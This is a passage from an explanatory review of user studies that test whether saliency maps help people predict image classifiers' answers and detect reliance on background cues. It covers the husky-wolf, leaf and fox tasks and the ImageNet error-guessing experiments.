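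A viewer who doesn't suspect the tag may also look only at images without one, where the map can't mark it. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanation methods may still reveal unsuspected cues, because their output differs between networks with and without the cue. But someone checking a single network has no version without the cue to compare it with, and maps also differ between networks trained on the same data.

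### Huskies, wolves and leaves

The best evidence that maps can help comes from Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*. They tested whether people could learn to predict a network's answers, rather than asking whether they trusted it. They used 1,150 Mechanical Turk workers in total and about 240 for each of three tasks.

Each worker completed three sessions. In each, they studied five images with the network's answers and, in most groups, one type of map. They then guessed the network's answers for seven new images without maps. Some workers never saw maps. Others saw maps from a program that marks eye-catching areas without using the network, to check whether any coloured picture would help by making people more attentive.

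In the first task, a network told huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. In the second, a network sorted leaves into two plant families that are hard to tell apart by shape. In the third, a ResNet-50 often confused red foxes with kit foxes. In the first and third tasks, the researchers chose images so that the network was wrong half the time, so a worker who always named the right animal would have predicted only half of the network's answers. The table gives the share of correct predictions, averaged over the three sessions.

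| Maps during training | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Red or kit fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 75% | 60% |
| Eye-catching areas | 59% | 77% | 56% |
| Plain gradient | 66% | 85% | 60% |
| SmoothGrad | 74% | 85% | 56% |
| Grad-CAM | 82% | 83% | 54% |

On huskies and wolves, SmoothGrad maps raised the share by 12 points and Grad-CAM maps by 21. Both gains were statistically significant, but the gain from plain gradient maps was not. On leaves, SmoothGrad and plain gradient maps helped significantly, but Grad-CAM maps did not. Of the six methods tested, only SmoothGrad helped significantly in both tasks.

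Colin and colleagues suggest that the size of the relevant feature explains this. A plain gradient map breaks a stretch of snow into scattered specks, so a viewer can't tell whether the network uses the snow as a whole or many small details. Smoothing makes the area easier to recognise. The leaf network used fine features such as veins and edges. The specks obscure these less, and Grad-CAM's maps are too coarse to separate them. The researchers did not test this explanation, but it gives a reason to smooth a map when checking whether a network relies on a large area of background.

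No method helped with the foxes. The researchers attribute this to maps showing where to look but not which features the network uses there. A viewer who sees a highlighted ear can't tell whether a pointed or a rounded ear counts as evidence for a kit fox. The researchers also measured how similar the highlighted areas of the two classes looked, and maps helped less when the areas were more alike. In the husky task, knowing where to look was enough because snow and grass are easy to tell apart.

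Across the tasks, how well a map scored in the deletion test had a weak and possibly negative relation to how useful it was to viewers.

### Guessing a network's mistakes

Shen and Huang (*How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?*, 2020) found that maps can make people worse at predicting a network's errors. They showed Mechanical Turk workers ImageNet photographs that a network had misclassified, gave them the correct label, and asked which of five other labels the network had chosen. Some workers also saw five maps of each photograph: one from SmoothGrad, one from Grad-CAM and three from a method that searches for a small region sufficient for the network's answer.

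In the better-controlled of two experiments, separate groups of workers saw the same 200 photographs, either with or without maps. Workers with maps chose the right label 63 percent of the time, compared with 73 percent for those without. For 18 photographs in which the background or scene had apparently caused the mistake, workers with maps were right 41 percent of the time and those without 59 percent. One such photograph showed a bathroom that the network labelled "shower curtain" although no curtain was visible.

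The maps may have drawn workers' attention away from an easy clue, the bathroom. The four wrong options came at random from ImageNet's labels, so anyone who noticed the bathroom had a good chance of picking "shower curtain". A worker who studied a highlighted tap might have looked for a label that resembled a tap. This is only a guess, and because the workers saw all five maps together, we can't tell from the study whether SmoothGrad alone would have had the same effect. The researchers also judged by eye which mistakes came from the background, without changing the background to check.

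### Why the results differ

In the husky task, viewers could test their reading of the map against the network's answers for several images. Some of those answers were wrong, and viewers could notice that the network called a husky on snow a wolf. Even without maps, their accuracy rose from 56 percent in the first session to 63 percent in the last. A map that drew their attention to the snow helped them find a rule they could check on the next image.

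The workers in the caption study had no such check, and had only the brightness of the maps to judge how much the network used the picture and the caption. Shen and Huang's workers saw the network's mistakes one at a time, with no sequence of examples to learn a rule from. In the 2022 study of dog breeds, viewers had to think of a cue to look for, then decide whether it was serious enough to reject the network.

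*Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) found that saliency maps helped participants learn about some features the network was sensitive to, but were of limited use for predicting its answers on new images. This result is for maps from LRP, a method that passes a network's output back through the layers according to fixed rules, not for SmoothGrad maps.

The husky task also can't reveal false alarms, because the network really did use the background. A method that highlights the background for every network would have helped viewers just as much. To judge whether a map that highlights the background deserves attention, viewers also need to know how often networks that don't rely on the background produce such maps.

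Suppose 10 out of 100 networks rely on the background. Maps lead viewers to suspect 8 of these 10, but also 45 of the other 90. The viewers find most of the networks that rely on the background, but only 8 of the 53 networks they suspect actually do. The husky study measures something like the 8 out of 10, and the caption study bears on the 45 out of 90.

### Trusting a map that falls on the object

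The caption study tested whether people wrongly blame something outside the object, but it used written words instead of natural scenery. None of these experiments directly measured the opposite error, in which people trust a network because its map falls on the object when the network actually relies on the background.

There is indirect evidence that people reason this way. In the 2020 dog-breed study, 40 percent of the participants with SmoothGrad maps explained their rating of the sound network by saying the map highlighted the part they expected. Their conclusion was correct, but the same reasoning would fail if a flawed network produced a similar map. The study doesn't report separately how people rated such maps.

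In the 2022 study, SmoothGrad maps lowered the median rating of the flawed network, so they did not create false trust overall. But that median may combine ratings based on maps that exposed the cue with ratings based on maps that looked reassuring.

*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), a position paper, cites experiments in which people took the presence of an explanation as a sign that an AI system was competent, whatever the explanation contained. If this also applies to image maps, even a map with scattered highlights could increase trust in the classifier. The paper recommends making users look for faults, for example by asking them why the system's recommendation might be wrong.

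In 2026, Bhusal and colleagues showed plain gradient maps from three differently trained networks to 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision. The students rated whether each map gave enough information to understand the decision and whether it made them trust the classification. These ratings measure how convincing a map is, but they don't test whether the network deserves that trust. Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023) had already criticised user studies that rely on subjective questions without an objective measure of success.

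*Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026) gave 200 participants from 21 countries a task with right answers. They looked at maps of photographs with at least two objects and tried to work out which object each map was meant to explain. This tests whether a map points clearly to that object, but not whether the network used it.

To measure the second error, researchers would need a network whose answers are known to change with the background. They could choose photographs where the map highlights the object rather than the background, show them to two groups, only one of which also sees the maps, and ask both whether the network would give the same answer on a new background. If the group with maps wrongly said yes more often, the maps would have caused misplaced trust.
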